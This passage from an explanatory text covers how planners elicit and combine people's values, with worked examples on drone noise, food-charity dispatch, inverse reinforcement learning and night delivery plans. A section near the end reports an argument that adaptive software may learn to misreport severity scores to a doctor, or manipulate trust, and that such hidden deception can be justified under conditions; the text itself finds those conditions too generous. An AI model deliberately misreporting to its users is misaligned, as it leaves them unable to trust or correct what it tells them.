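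If the noise coefficient is −0.04 and the cost coefficient is −0.20, the weight is $0.20 a month for each daily flight. A plan with 50 flights and no charge scores −2.0, as does a plan with ten flights and an $8 charge, so residents should split evenly between them. If the charge is only $6, the quieter plan scores −1.6, and about 60% should choose it.

With 400 households under the route, this number makes removing one daily flight worth $80 a month, or about $2.67 per flight. The planner should take any detour over empty land that costs less than that. Careless answers tend to pull both coefficients towards zero but leave their ratio roughly unchanged, so towns should compare their weights rather than their raw coefficients.

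The weight also depends on how much money people have. If a poorer neighbourhood dislikes the drones just as much, but each dollar matters twice as much there, the cost coefficient is −0.40 and the weight falls to $0.10. A planner that used each neighbourhood's own weight would send more drones over the poorer one, even though its residents dislike them just as much. Using one weight for the whole city avoids this. Another remedy is to measure the trade-off in something other than money, such as later deliveries, but a later delivery means little to residents who never order anything.

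Long surveys tire people, so software can choose each question based on earlier answers, as *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) did when asking about policies for which Covid-19 patients to treat first.

### Deliberation

A choice experiment records what people think before they discuss the matter with anyone. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes the objection of deliberation theorists that polls ignore how people learn and change their minds. Organisers of a deliberation typically invite a random sample of residents, let them question experts, and have them discuss the trade-offs in small groups.

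Discussion can change the answers a great deal. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas brought customers together for weekend discussions. The share willing to pay more each month for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%.

The later figure reflects more information and is probably a better guide to what those customers would stand by. But the other customers were billed without having taken part in the weekend of discussion. A company that based its prices on the 84% figure might have faced a revolt from this larger group, among whom the figure was still 52%, unless it explained its reasons to them as well. Deliberation also takes days and involves few people, so it seems better suited to choosing among a few plans, or to setting limits, than to estimating a weight.

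### WeBuildAI and the food charity

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) combined several of these methods in a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. The charity finds volunteers to drive food that is about to expire from shops and caterers to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and each handled over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

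The charity wanted software that would share food more fairly and save the dispatchers work. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient keeps volunteers' drives short but leaves poorer neighbourhoods with less.

The researchers began with 23 participants from four groups: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors. Fifteen stayed to the end. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues did not include the people who eat the food, explaining that they seldom know how it reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf.

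#### Building a model of each person

The factors came from earlier work on what people connected with the charity considered fair, which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo describe in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The factors included the volunteer's travel time, the size of the recipient, the level of poverty and access to food in the neighbourhood it serves, and how long ago the recipient last received a donation.

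Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. Software used the choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each factor. In a later session, participants wrote their own rules by awarding points for each factor, and tried them on a few more pairs. Thirteen then compared another 50 to 100 pairs so that the software could update its estimate.

Finally, the researchers showed each of the remaining 15 participants both models without revealing which was which. They went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers to 50 new comparisons. Ten people chose the model the software had learned and five chose their own rules. The learned models predicted between 56% and 94% of a person's new answers.

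Going back and forth between cases and rules helped people make up their minds. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count. The director of a shelter kept his own rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought, reasonably, that policy should come from principles and not from individual cases. So the model that best predicts a person's choices isn't always the one that person would endorse.

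#### Combining the models

When a donation arrives, the software uses each person's model to rank every possible recipient. It combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives no points for last place and one more point for each higher place. Suppose one person's model ranks a nearby pantry first, a shelter second and a distant pantry third, while another's ranks the shelter first, the distant pantry second and the nearby pantry third. The shelter wins with three points, against two for the nearby pantry and one for the distant one. The Borda count tends to favour options that most people rank fairly high.

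All but one of the participants thought that some groups' votes should count for more. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three employees therefore had about 15% of the vote. That is a lot of power for the organisation that commissioned the software, though the other groups agreed to it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last, as donors have no further part in the process once the food has left.

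The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with the points each one received and how each group ranked it, and makes the final decision.

#### Distance and need

Lee and colleagues ran the software on past donations and compared its choices with those of the human dispatchers. The software distributed food more equitably without hurting efficiency, as they defined those terms: more of the food went to recipients in greater need, and donations traveled no farther.

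This is a good result for the charity, but it is weak evidence of how much extra driving a fairer distribution is worth, because the dispatchers' choices, like Gap's old schedules, fell short of the trade-off curve. The test also couldn't show whether volunteers would sign up for the new trips or whether the pantries would accept the food. Participants said they trusted the software and thought it fair, but they had spent months building it, and a volunteer who joined the following year might feel differently.

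### How asking goes wrong

People don't always give the same answer twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed more than 400 people pairs of kidney patients over three to five sessions, and included the same six pairs in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If a person gives her usual answer to a hard case only 80% of the time, no model can predict her answer to that case with much better than 80% accuracy.

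Some participants came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. The difference matters because a changed answer should count if the participant has reconsidered, but not if she was tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone. A designer can repeat some questions, ask people why they changed their answers, and treat options as equal when people keep switching between them. The weights should also expire. In their earlier review, Delgado and colleagues describe a project in which a participant's model would go on voting for her indefinitely, even if her preferences changed.

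Wording also affects answers. In the kidney survey, the researchers gave age as an example of something a policy might consider, and age became the most common suggestion by a wide margin. They acknowledge that the example probably had an effect. In WeBuildAI, many participants found the pairwise comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while one volunteer called writing rules "robotic".

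When people are asked to value something in money, their answers can depend heavily on whether they would be gaining it or giving it up. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that people asked for about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. A survey under a flight path could ask residents what they would pay for quiet or what they would accept for losing it, and a planner using the second answer would take far longer detours. More careful wording won't remove this gap. Someone has to decide whether the residents are entitled to quiet, and the city council is better suited to do that than whoever drafts the questionnaire.

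People may also misstate what they want. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) lists strategy, social image and fear of punishment among the reasons. A resident who knows that her answer will move drones away from her house has a reason to name a huge figure, and a warehouse worker may not admit to her employer that she is exhausted. Anonymous answers help with fear and embarrassment. Strategic exaggeration is harder to prevent, but a choice experiment with a believable charge at least makes people consider paying for what they ask for.

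#### When none of the options is any good

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, make a more basic criticism. They studied how San Francisco assigned children to schools. Families could rank any of 72 elementary schools, and software placed each child as high on the family's list as it could. The district hoped this would make its schools more equal and less segregated. In 2018 it voted to redesign the system, partly because segregation had got worse.

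The rankings reflected what families could manage as much as what they valued. Some parents toured many schools, while others lacked the time. A parent without a car couldn't choose a distant school with no bus service. Well-off white parents told the researchers that their friends all favoured the same few schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

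The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, so that children wouldn't have to leave to get a decent education. Parents can't express that by ranking the existing schools. Similarly, a resident who wants shorter flying hours can't say so when the only choice is between drones over the front garden and drones over the back.

Robertson and Salehi still think preferences are useful, especially where the people consulted have roughly equal power. They suggest letting families say how much they care about distance or language programmes, comment on the system's rules, and discuss the results with one another. Better information can also help. In 2014 a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, used simulations to show the district that a proposed change to its priorities would make access less equal, and officials rejected the change.

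A simpler precaution is to include "neither of these" in every question. If many people choose it, the designer should go back to interviews. But this helps only if the operator is willing to change the options. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key decisions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) repeats a warning about "participation-washing", which includes using people's involvement to justify an aim the organisers had already chosen. Before asking anyone, an operator can guard against that charge by publishing what the answers could change.

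#### From principle to plan

Asking people whether they agree with a principle is a poor way to predict how they will react to a plan. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that 76% of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. Boston's school district had also surveyed families before announcing the timetable it soon withdrew.

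This doesn't make people hypocrites, because "share the traffic fairly" doesn't tell them how many cars will pass their own window, and they can learn that only from a plan. The best remedy is to show people what a proposed weight would do to their own street or shift, then let them revise their answers. WeBuildAI did something similar when it showed participants which recipients their models would choose.

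### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

Interviews are expensive, so projects like the Wikipedia study, which interviewed 16 people, tend to be small. Language models could make interviews much cheaper. In the 2025 conference paper *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model ask people open questions and then predict their decisions in new cases. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions people had written themselves, and answering the questions took no more effort than writing the instructions.

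Companies have since run such interviews on a large scale. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study in which its model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. In 2026 it reported on interviews with about 81,000 Claude users in 70 languages. These studies show that a model can hold many conversations, but Anthropic didn't ask people for trade-offs that a planner could use. The larger study also reached only Claude users who chose to take part. An operator that interviewed its customers this way would miss the neighbours, as Amazon's count of customer inquiries tends to.

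Models can also help people suggest options beyond a fixed list. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), by Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia, describes one method. A language model drafts statements based on what people have written in their own words, and an algorithm picks a short list that represents each sizeable group in proportion to its size. One of the paper's tests used residents' ideas for improving a city. A town could use such a list in a choice experiment, so that the options come from residents and not from the operator.

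An AI interviewer that adapts its questions to each person can lead each person differently, which makes bias harder to spot than in a printed questionnaire. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that a writing assistant set up to favour one side of an argument shifted the opinions of the people who wrote with it. It therefore seems wise to keep the wording of the questions that produce the weights the same for everyone and let the model adapt only the conversation around them.

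Delgado, Madaio and colleagues noted in 2023 that some researchers had begun to use model-generated answers as a proxy for human experience. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). When they asked models to answer as members of a particular group, the answers often resembled what outsiders think of the group more than what its members say, and they varied less than real people's answers. Generated answers may be good enough for finding confusing questions in a draft survey, but they are a poor basis for setting a weight on noise. Communities differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate, and a model with no data from a particular street can draw on little except other people's assumptions about it.

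## Learning the trade-off from what people do

A resident who tells a survey that she values quiet may mean it, but she gives up nothing by saying so. Economists since Paul Samuelson have preferred to infer people's values from what they give up when they choose, and they call these values *revealed preferences*. Engineers now use software to do much the same. They collect records of what people did and work out which weights would explain it.

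The records may be choices, such as which of two shifts a worker takes, or demonstrations of a whole task, such as a driver's route home. They may also be corrections. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) let people push a robot arm as it moved. The software treated each push as evidence that the person preferred the new path to the old one, and changed how the arm did the rest of the task. Staff provide the same sort of evidence when they override a scheduler.

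### Working backwards from a choice

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an objective from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with an objective and learns behaviour that scores well on it.

The analyst first lists what people might care about, such as time and injury, and gives each option a score that depends on the unknown weights. She then needs a rule that connects scores to behaviour. If she assumed that people always pick the best option, a single slip would rule out the true weights. The usual rule allows for mistakes by making better options exponentially more likely:

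chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(κ × score)

κ measures how reliably people choose what suits them, and when it is zero they choose at random. If scores are in seconds and κ is 0.2, an option that is 10 seconds better is about 7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that is 20 seconds better is about 55 times as likely. With two options, this is the same formula as in choice experiments.

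Finally, she tries different weights and gives more credence to those that make the observed choices likely. We can take numbers from the game that Bhat and Shi (2023) built for *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, in which a soldier searches buildings that may contain a gunman. Using an armoured robot adds about 15 seconds. A soldier who goes in without it loses 5 health points if a gunman is there.

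Suppose a player would give up 5, 10 or 20 seconds to save one health point, and the analyst initially thinks each equally likely. The player goes in alone when the chance of a gunman is 20%, which costs one health point on average. She takes the robot when the chance is 40%, which would otherwise cost two. With κ at 0.2, the analyst's beliefs change like this:

| Seconds per health point | Chance of going alone at 20% | Chance of taking the robot at 40% | Belief after both choices |
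|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 27% | 23% |
| 10 | 73% | 73% | 51% |
| 20 | 27% | 99% | 26% |

The last column is the product of the two chances in each row, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The average weight is now about 11 seconds per health point, so a planner using it would recommend the robot whenever the chance of a gunman was above about 26%. Two choices leave a lot of doubt about the weight, but a few dozen would remove most of it if the assumptions are right.

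### What Google learned from drivers

A driver crossing a city makes many choices, and the software has to compare the route she took with the others she could have taken. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's engineers did this for the world's roads, training on about 110 million trips. The fastest route exactly matched the driver's actual route 39% of the time. Adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 43%, and using weights learned from the trips raised it to 50%.

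The engineers trained separate models for different regions. Each model did worse outside its own region, which suggests that drivers' preferences, or at least their roads, differ from place to place. The method also corrected for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road, so the software learned to send people along it.

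The weights are learned only from trips by people using navigation, so they reflect what drivers want. A resident's sleep affects the weights only if drivers avoid her street for their own reasons. Replacing hand-set weights with learned ones can therefore make a route planner better for its users while leaving the weight on noise at zero.

The engineers also acknowledge that many different objectives can produce the same routes. If the woman driving home late always takes the main road, she may be sparing the forty households on the residential street, or she may dislike its speed bumps. Observing whether she also avoids a quiet street without speed bumps would distinguish these explanations, but observing more trips of the same kind would not.

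### A robot that trades time against health

Bhat and Shi used their game to test whether people benefit when a robot adopts their values. The study, presented at a 2024 conference, involved 54 students at the University of Michigan. At each of 40 buildings, a robot advised the player whether to take the armoured robot along, and the player decided. Everyone played three missions, each with a different version of the advising robot, and rated their trust in it after every building.

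One adviser assumed that players shared its weights and learned nothing from their choices. Another estimated the player's weights from her choices, but used them only to predict her behaviour and trust. It still gave the advice that best served its own weights. The third adopted the player's weights as its own.

For 30 of the students, the software started with a good estimate of what similar people valued, taken from earlier players. For the other 24, it started with no such information.

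| | Learned nothing | Learned, but kept its own weights | Adopted the player's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, good starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no information | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (out of 40), no information | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance, good starting estimate | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Performance, no information | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

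Performance combines the health and time a player had left, weighted by how much she said each mattered to her. Differences in performance were not statistically significant. When no good starting estimate was available, players trusted the adviser far more and found it less frustrating if it adopted their weights. An adviser that learned their values but did not act on them had almost no advantage.

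With a good starting estimate, adopting each player's weights didn't increase trust. Players said they would be less willing to rely on the adviser that adapted to them than on the one that learned nothing, perhaps because the adapting adviser was less predictable. Players in this group also trusted the adviser that learned nothing much more than players in the other group did, so its built-in weights were probably close to what these players wanted. For an operator with decent local data, a fixed weight that suits most people may be as good as one that keeps adjusting, and people can get used to a fixed weight.

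The students were similar in age and mostly cared more about health than time, so one estimate could fit nearly all of them, which would be harder in a real town. The player also bore all the consequences of her own choices, whereas most disputes over drones and traffic arise because one person's choices affect somebody else.

### Local driving customs

Drivers follow customs that aren't in any traffic law, such as how large a gap to leave or when to let someone in. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (2023) points out that many systems that learn to drive from examples do not distinguish between regional norms. A car may therefore bring one country's habits to another.

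In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide driving into a general part, which they assume carries over between countries, and a set of local weights. They trained a model on German highway recordings, kept the general part, and refitted the weights using 1.33% of their Chinese data or 2.2% of their American data.

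In one Chinese example, the refitted model's error in time to collision (how long before a car would hit the one ahead at current speeds) averaged 0.9 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for a model trained on 30% of the Chinese data. But the two were different types of model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using German driving data. The tests also used recorded traffic, in which nobody could react to the car.

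Some of the apparent differences in custom may be due to congestion. Speeds were mostly between 15 and 45 metres a second in Germany but below 25 in the other two countries. The American recordings come from a 2005 project that filmed Californian freeways around rush hour, when drivers had little choice about their speed.

Lu and colleagues note that customs sometimes go against the traffic rules, so a car that copies local drivers faithfully will copy their tailgating too. One solution is to let the learned weights choose only among manoeuvres that pass a separate safety check. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that works this way. It learned from more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas and then drove itself in heavy traffic on the Strip.

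### Asking about facts or asking about rules

A system that enforces a local norm has to predict what people would condemn, not just what they do. One shortcut is to have people label the facts and let software apply the rule. If a building bans large dogs, for example, people label which dogs are large, and the software flags those dogs as violations.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that inferring violations from people's factual descriptions produces harsher judgements than asking people whether a rule was broken. They wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments, and each code banned three features. For each code, they showed participants a set of 2,000 photographs or snippets of text. Some participants said whether each feature was present, without being told the rule, and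 the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Others read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people judged each item in each way.

The factual questions produced more violations, even though the two methods should logically agree. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the labellers which setting the facts were for didn't close the gap.

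Software trained on the factual labels was also more likely to find violations where people who had read the rule saw none. Using these labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50–95% of the training data. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because a mistake could harm someone, while a mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world.

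A town that wants to fine the owners of loud motorbikes should ask people whether each motorbike's noise breaks the rule, not just whether it is "loud". If it fined the owner of every motorbike that people called loud, it would probably punish some owners whom the same people would have let off. The town should also ask its own residents, because the participants in this study were online workers judging invented rules, and leniency may vary between places as much as tolerance of noise does.

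### When behaviour reveals constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning attributes behaviour to the values on the analyst's list. If she leaves out something that affects people's choices, the method attributes its effect to something that is on the list.

Suppose a warehouse worker keeps up the expected pace on nine days out of ten because she could lose her job if she didn't. With κ set to 1, keeping pace must score 2.2 points higher than slowing down to produce those odds. An analyst who considers only pace and rest would conclude that she likes working fast. If fear of dismissal accounts for 5 of the points in favour of keeping pace, then without that fear slowing down would score 2.8 points higher, and she would keep pace only about 6% of the time. An analyst who included the fear would conclude from the same records that she prefers to slow down.

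Adding the threat to the list doesn't help if every worker faces the same threat every day, because the analyst then can't separate its effect from the effect of pace. The analyst needs records from times or places where the threat was weaker, such as during Amazon's pause on write-ups in 2020.

House prices raise the same problem. Jon Nelson (2004) reviewed studies of houses near North American airports and found that each extra decibel took about 0.5–0.6% off the price. If a noisy house costs $300,000, one that is 10 decibels quieter therefore costs perhaps $15,000 to $18,000 more. Someone who buys the noisy house when she could afford either reveals something about how she values quiet, but a family that can't borrow the extra money reveals only its budget. People in Phoenix who bought their homes before September 2014 hadn't chosen the new flight paths.

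People can also stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster called this *adaptive preference formation* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a resident gives up on her garden after a year of drones, she is no longer outside for them to disturb. Records of how people use their gardens would then suggest that quiet there has little value.

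More generally, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that an analyst can't infer from behaviour alone both what people want and how well they pursue it, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A driver who always takes the slow motorway may like motorways or may not know the shortcut. The analyst has to assume something about people's competence, and κ is a crude version of that assumption.

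Behaviour is still useful evidence, and it is most informative when people have real alternatives, know about them and bear the consequences of their own choices. Gap's staff swapping shifts through an app come fairly close to meeting these conditions. When a worker is under threat or a tenant has no savings, asking them what they value is better, despite the problems with surveys.

### When behaviour depends on the machine

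Google's demonstrations came from people who already had the app open. A driver who follows a suggested route without thinking counts as having chosen it, so the old objective can influence the records that engineers use to learn the new one. Asking drivers to choose between two routes, without marking either as recommended, would give clearer evidence of what they prefer.

People also change their behaviour once they know a system responds to it. The residents who sent Waze false crash reports were trying to influence its routes, and software that learned from those reports would treat the crashes as real.

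The weight a person gives each value may also depend on where she is. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that travellers prefer efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas. Averaging their trips would give sustainability a single weight that is too high for open country and too low for the town centre, where most of the affected people live.

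### Learning from groups that disagree

Suppose 90 residents under a flight path work by day and want no drones at night, while 10 nurses work nights and want no drones by day. A model with a single set of weights learns that daytime flights are fine, because that fits 90% of the answers, and treats the other 10% as mistakes. The planner then sends drones over the nurses' homes all day while they sleep. Collecting more answers reduces the model's estimated uncertainty but doesn't correct the error.

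The usual way of training AI systems on people's preferences has this weakness because it fits one scoring formula to all the answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even a majority vote on each label can leave some social groups underrepresented. Recent methods try to preserve the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single formula with a small set of formulas that together explain the conflicting answers, without sorting people into groups beforehand. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a society mostly agrees on what its values mean, then looks for clusters of people who weight them differently, so the nurses would get their own cluster.

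*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns from a crowd's choices between recorded behaviours, without knowing who made which choice. The software represents each behaviour as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected behaviour from the preferred one, and finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. A new user then answers some comparisons, and the software works out how much each direction matters to her.

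In one test, a kitchen robot could open a microwave or move a kettle, and two users wanted opposite things. A model with one formula for both users predicted their choices 50% of the time, no better than chance. The new method predicted 90% of choices without information about who had given each answer, and 100% with it. With four possible tasks, those figures fell to 72% and 78%.

Getting the robot to do what each user wanted was much harder. With two tasks, it succeeded 33% of the time when the answers were anonymous, against 27% for the single formula. With four, it succeeded less than 5% of the time when the answers were anonymous and 66% when they were linked to the users who gave them. This gap matters because anonymity protects people who fear their employer. The users also appear to have been simulated, each wanting only one thing, which is rarely true of real people.

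Even a perfect model of the disagreement wouldn't settle what to do about it. A kitchen robot can open the microwave for one person and move the kettle for another, but the nurses and their neighbours have to live under the same flight path, so one choice must apply to all of them.

### When a system adapts to each user

Swaminathan and Danks (2024) argue in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* that adapting a system to each person creates a new problem if the system is also judged by an outside standard, even though adaptation may seem to remove the need for compromise. In their example, a doctor uses diagnostic software that is rewarded when she and the software together diagnose patients accurately. The doctor also wants to perform interesting operations, so she tends to judge patients sicker than they are.

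Suppose she adds two points to whatever severity the software reports. If a patient's true score is 5 and the software reports 5, she settles on 7. If it reports 3, she settles on 5 and the software gets its reward. Software that learns by trial and error will therefore learn to report 3, though nobody programmed it to deceive her. If she notices that the reported scores seem too low and starts adding three points, the software will learn to report 2.

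Swaminathan and Danks call this *compensation*, and they think it will be hard to avoid. A system could try to learn and pursue the doctor's own goals, but it would learn them imperfectly, and it should not serve some of them. They accept hidden compensation under strict conditions. There must be good evidence that the user's values harm someone, and a reasonable person in that position would have to consent to the deception. The outside goal must be achievable and matter much more than the user's. The system must also compensate as little as possible and limit the side effects.

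Their argument shows that such software has a reason to mislead, but not how often it would. Simulations give the argument some support. Yaohui Guo, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang reported in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) that a robot would deliberately manipulate a person's trust if its model predicted that she would do the opposite of its advice whenever she distrusted it. Changing the objective to reward trust largely corrected this.

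The conditions for permissible deception seem too generous for a workplace or a town. A warehouse could claim to meet most of them while its scheduler understated fatigue scores to supervisors who allowed too many breaks. People who learned that one number had been adjusted for their benefit would also have reason to doubt all the others. A safer design keeps the estimate separate from the advice, so that the software that reports severity or fatigue is rewarded only for accuracy. If a hospital worries that a surgeon operates too readily, it can require a second opinion instead of altering the severity estimate.

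## Turning values into weights, limits and priorities

The nurses and their neighbours need a single flight plan, so someone has to turn their conflicting wishes into a rule that software can apply. Designers mostly use four forms. A *weighted sum* multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results. A *limit* rules out any plan that crosses a set threshold. A *strict priority order* puts one value ahead of all others and uses the rest only to break ties. A *worst-off rule* ranks plans by how each one affects the person it treats worst.

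The choice between a weight, a limit and a priority can matter as much as the numbers. Two designers who agree on the facts and care equally about sleep may end up with different plans because one treated sleep as a weight and the other as a limit.

### Four plans for night deliveries

Suppose a supermarket chain restocks its shops at night and its lorries wake people. Its software can choose from four plans:

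| Plan | Cost per night | Households woken per night | Nights a month the worst-hit household wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 40 | 4 |
| B | $1,200 | 22 | 9 |
| C | $1,450 | 15 | 3 |
| D | $1,600 | 5 | 2 |

Plan A spreads the lorries over many streets. It wakes the most households, but none more than four nights a month. Plan B sends most of the lorries down a few streets. It wakes about half as many households as Plan A but wakes one of them nine nights a month, so its disturbance is the most concentrated of the four plans. Plans C and D use quieter vehicles and longer routes.

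Each plan costs more than the one above it and wakes fewer households, so all four lie on the trade-off curve between cost and sleep.

### The weighted sum

The simplest weighted sum for the lorries is:

score = cost + (weight × households woken)

The lowest score wins. The weight is in dollars per household woken, and might come from a choice experiment or one of the other methods for asking people what they would trade. These are the scores at three weights:

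| Plan | Score at $8 | Score at $19 | Score at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **$1,320** | $1,760 | $2,200 |
| B | $1,376 | **$1,618** | $1,860 |
| C | $1,570 | $1,735 | $1,900 |
| D | $1,640 | $1,695 | **$1,750** |

B costs $200 more than A and spares 18 households, or about $11 each. D costs $400 more than B and spares another 17, or about $23.50 each. The planner therefore picks A if the weight is below about $11, B if it is between about $11 and $23.50, and D if it is higher.

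It never picks C. Going from B to C costs $250 and spares only seven households, or nearly $36 each, and at a weight high enough to justify that, D scores far better than C. Adding a second weight for the worst-hit household's nights doesn't change this result.

This is because running A two nights a week and D the other five would beat C whatever the weights. The mixture would wake an average of 15 households a night, the same as C. It would cost about $1,429, slightly less than C, and wake the worst-hit household at most about 2.6 nights a month. But a mixture's score always lies between the scores of its plans, so either A or D must score at least as well as the mixture, and therefore better than C.

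C still has one advantage over the mixture, which is that it never wakes more than 15 households in a night, whereas the mixture wakes 40 on two nights a week. A town may care about that difference, but an objective that adds up averages doesn't measure it.

With a weighted sum, a small change in the weight can also change the plan sharply. At a weight of $23 the planner wakes 22 households, and at $24 it wakes five. A survey estimate of $23, give or take $5, would be too imprecise to choose between those plans.

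Weighted sums are nevertheless common. Boston's school district used one to choose its timetable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how self-driving cars choose a path at every moment by adding up weighted penalties for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. According to Wang, nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible judgement about how to share risk among the people on the road.

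### Limits and the bare minimum

If the town sets a limit of 15 households a night, C is the cheapest acceptable plan. Any limit from 15 to 21 has the same result. A limit of 14 leaves only D, and a limit of four rules out every plan, which weights can't do. Limiting the wrong quantity can have a perverse result. A rule that no household may be woken more than four nights a month lets the chain use A, the plan that wakes the most people.

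C only just meets the limit of 15, in the same way that the developer included as few rent-stabilised flats as the rule allowed. (Laufer and colleagues call a limit trivial if it doesn't change the result at all, as a limit of 50 households wouldn't here.)

The limit makes the chain pay nearly $36 a household to get from B to C, but gives it no reason to go from C to D, which costs only $15 a household. Few residents who asked for a limit would have wanted this.

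Laufer and colleagues use city transport to illustrate the difference between a limit and an objective. A city can hire private companies that maximise profit while providing an agreed minimum level of service in poor neighbourhoods, or it can give a public agency a budget and tell it to maximise access. Both arrangements account for access and money, but the companies have no reason to exceed the minimum, while the agency has a reason to keep improving access until its budget runs out. However, the agency's objective doesn't reward it for spending less.

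A town can partly make up for the weakness of a limit by also keeping a weight on sleep. With a limit of 15 and a weight of more than $15 per household, the planner chooses D.

### Strict priority and the worst-off

If sleep has strict priority over cost, the planner picks D. It would also pick a plan that woke four households and cost $50,000. If cost has strict priority, it picks A, even if another plan costs a dollar more and wakes nobody. The second value rarely affects the choice, because real plans seldom tie exactly on the first.

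The kidney exchange that Freedman and colleagues simulated was an exception, because ties on the number of transplants were common. A designer can create ties on purpose by ignoring small differences. If the chain treats every plan within $500 of the cheapest as equal on cost, then A, B and C tie, and C ranks first because it wakes the fewest households.

The philosopher James Griffin distinguished these two kinds of priority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. One value *trumps* another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. In a weaker relation, which he called *discontinuity*, the first value can take priority once people have enough of the second. Few people believe that sleep trumps money, since that would mean spending the town's whole budget to prevent one more disturbed night. It's more plausible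 that sleep matters more than any further savings once the chain's costs are low enough for it to stay in business.

A planner that protects the worst-off also picks D, which wakes its worst-hit household only two nights a month. With a budget of $1,500, the planner picks C instead. It ranks B last, although a weighted sum picks B for a wide range of moderate weights. B costs more than A and is much worse for its worst-hit household, so a planner that counted only those two things would never choose B.

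The best-known defence of this approach is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit its least advantaged members. Rawls didn't intend this principle for decisions about lorries, and someone who loses sleep may be well off in other ways. John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that the rule lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to everyone else. D would still win if it woke 500 households a night, as long as it woke none of them more than two nights a month.

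The rule can also fail because of a single household. If a family beside the depot wakes ten nights a month under every plan, all four plans tie, and the rule gives the planner no reason to protect anyone else. The usual fix is to compare the next-worst household, then the one after that. A less extreme approach is to make each extra night for the same household count more than the last, as squaring the sleep debt did for the two shift rosters.

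### Averaging across communities

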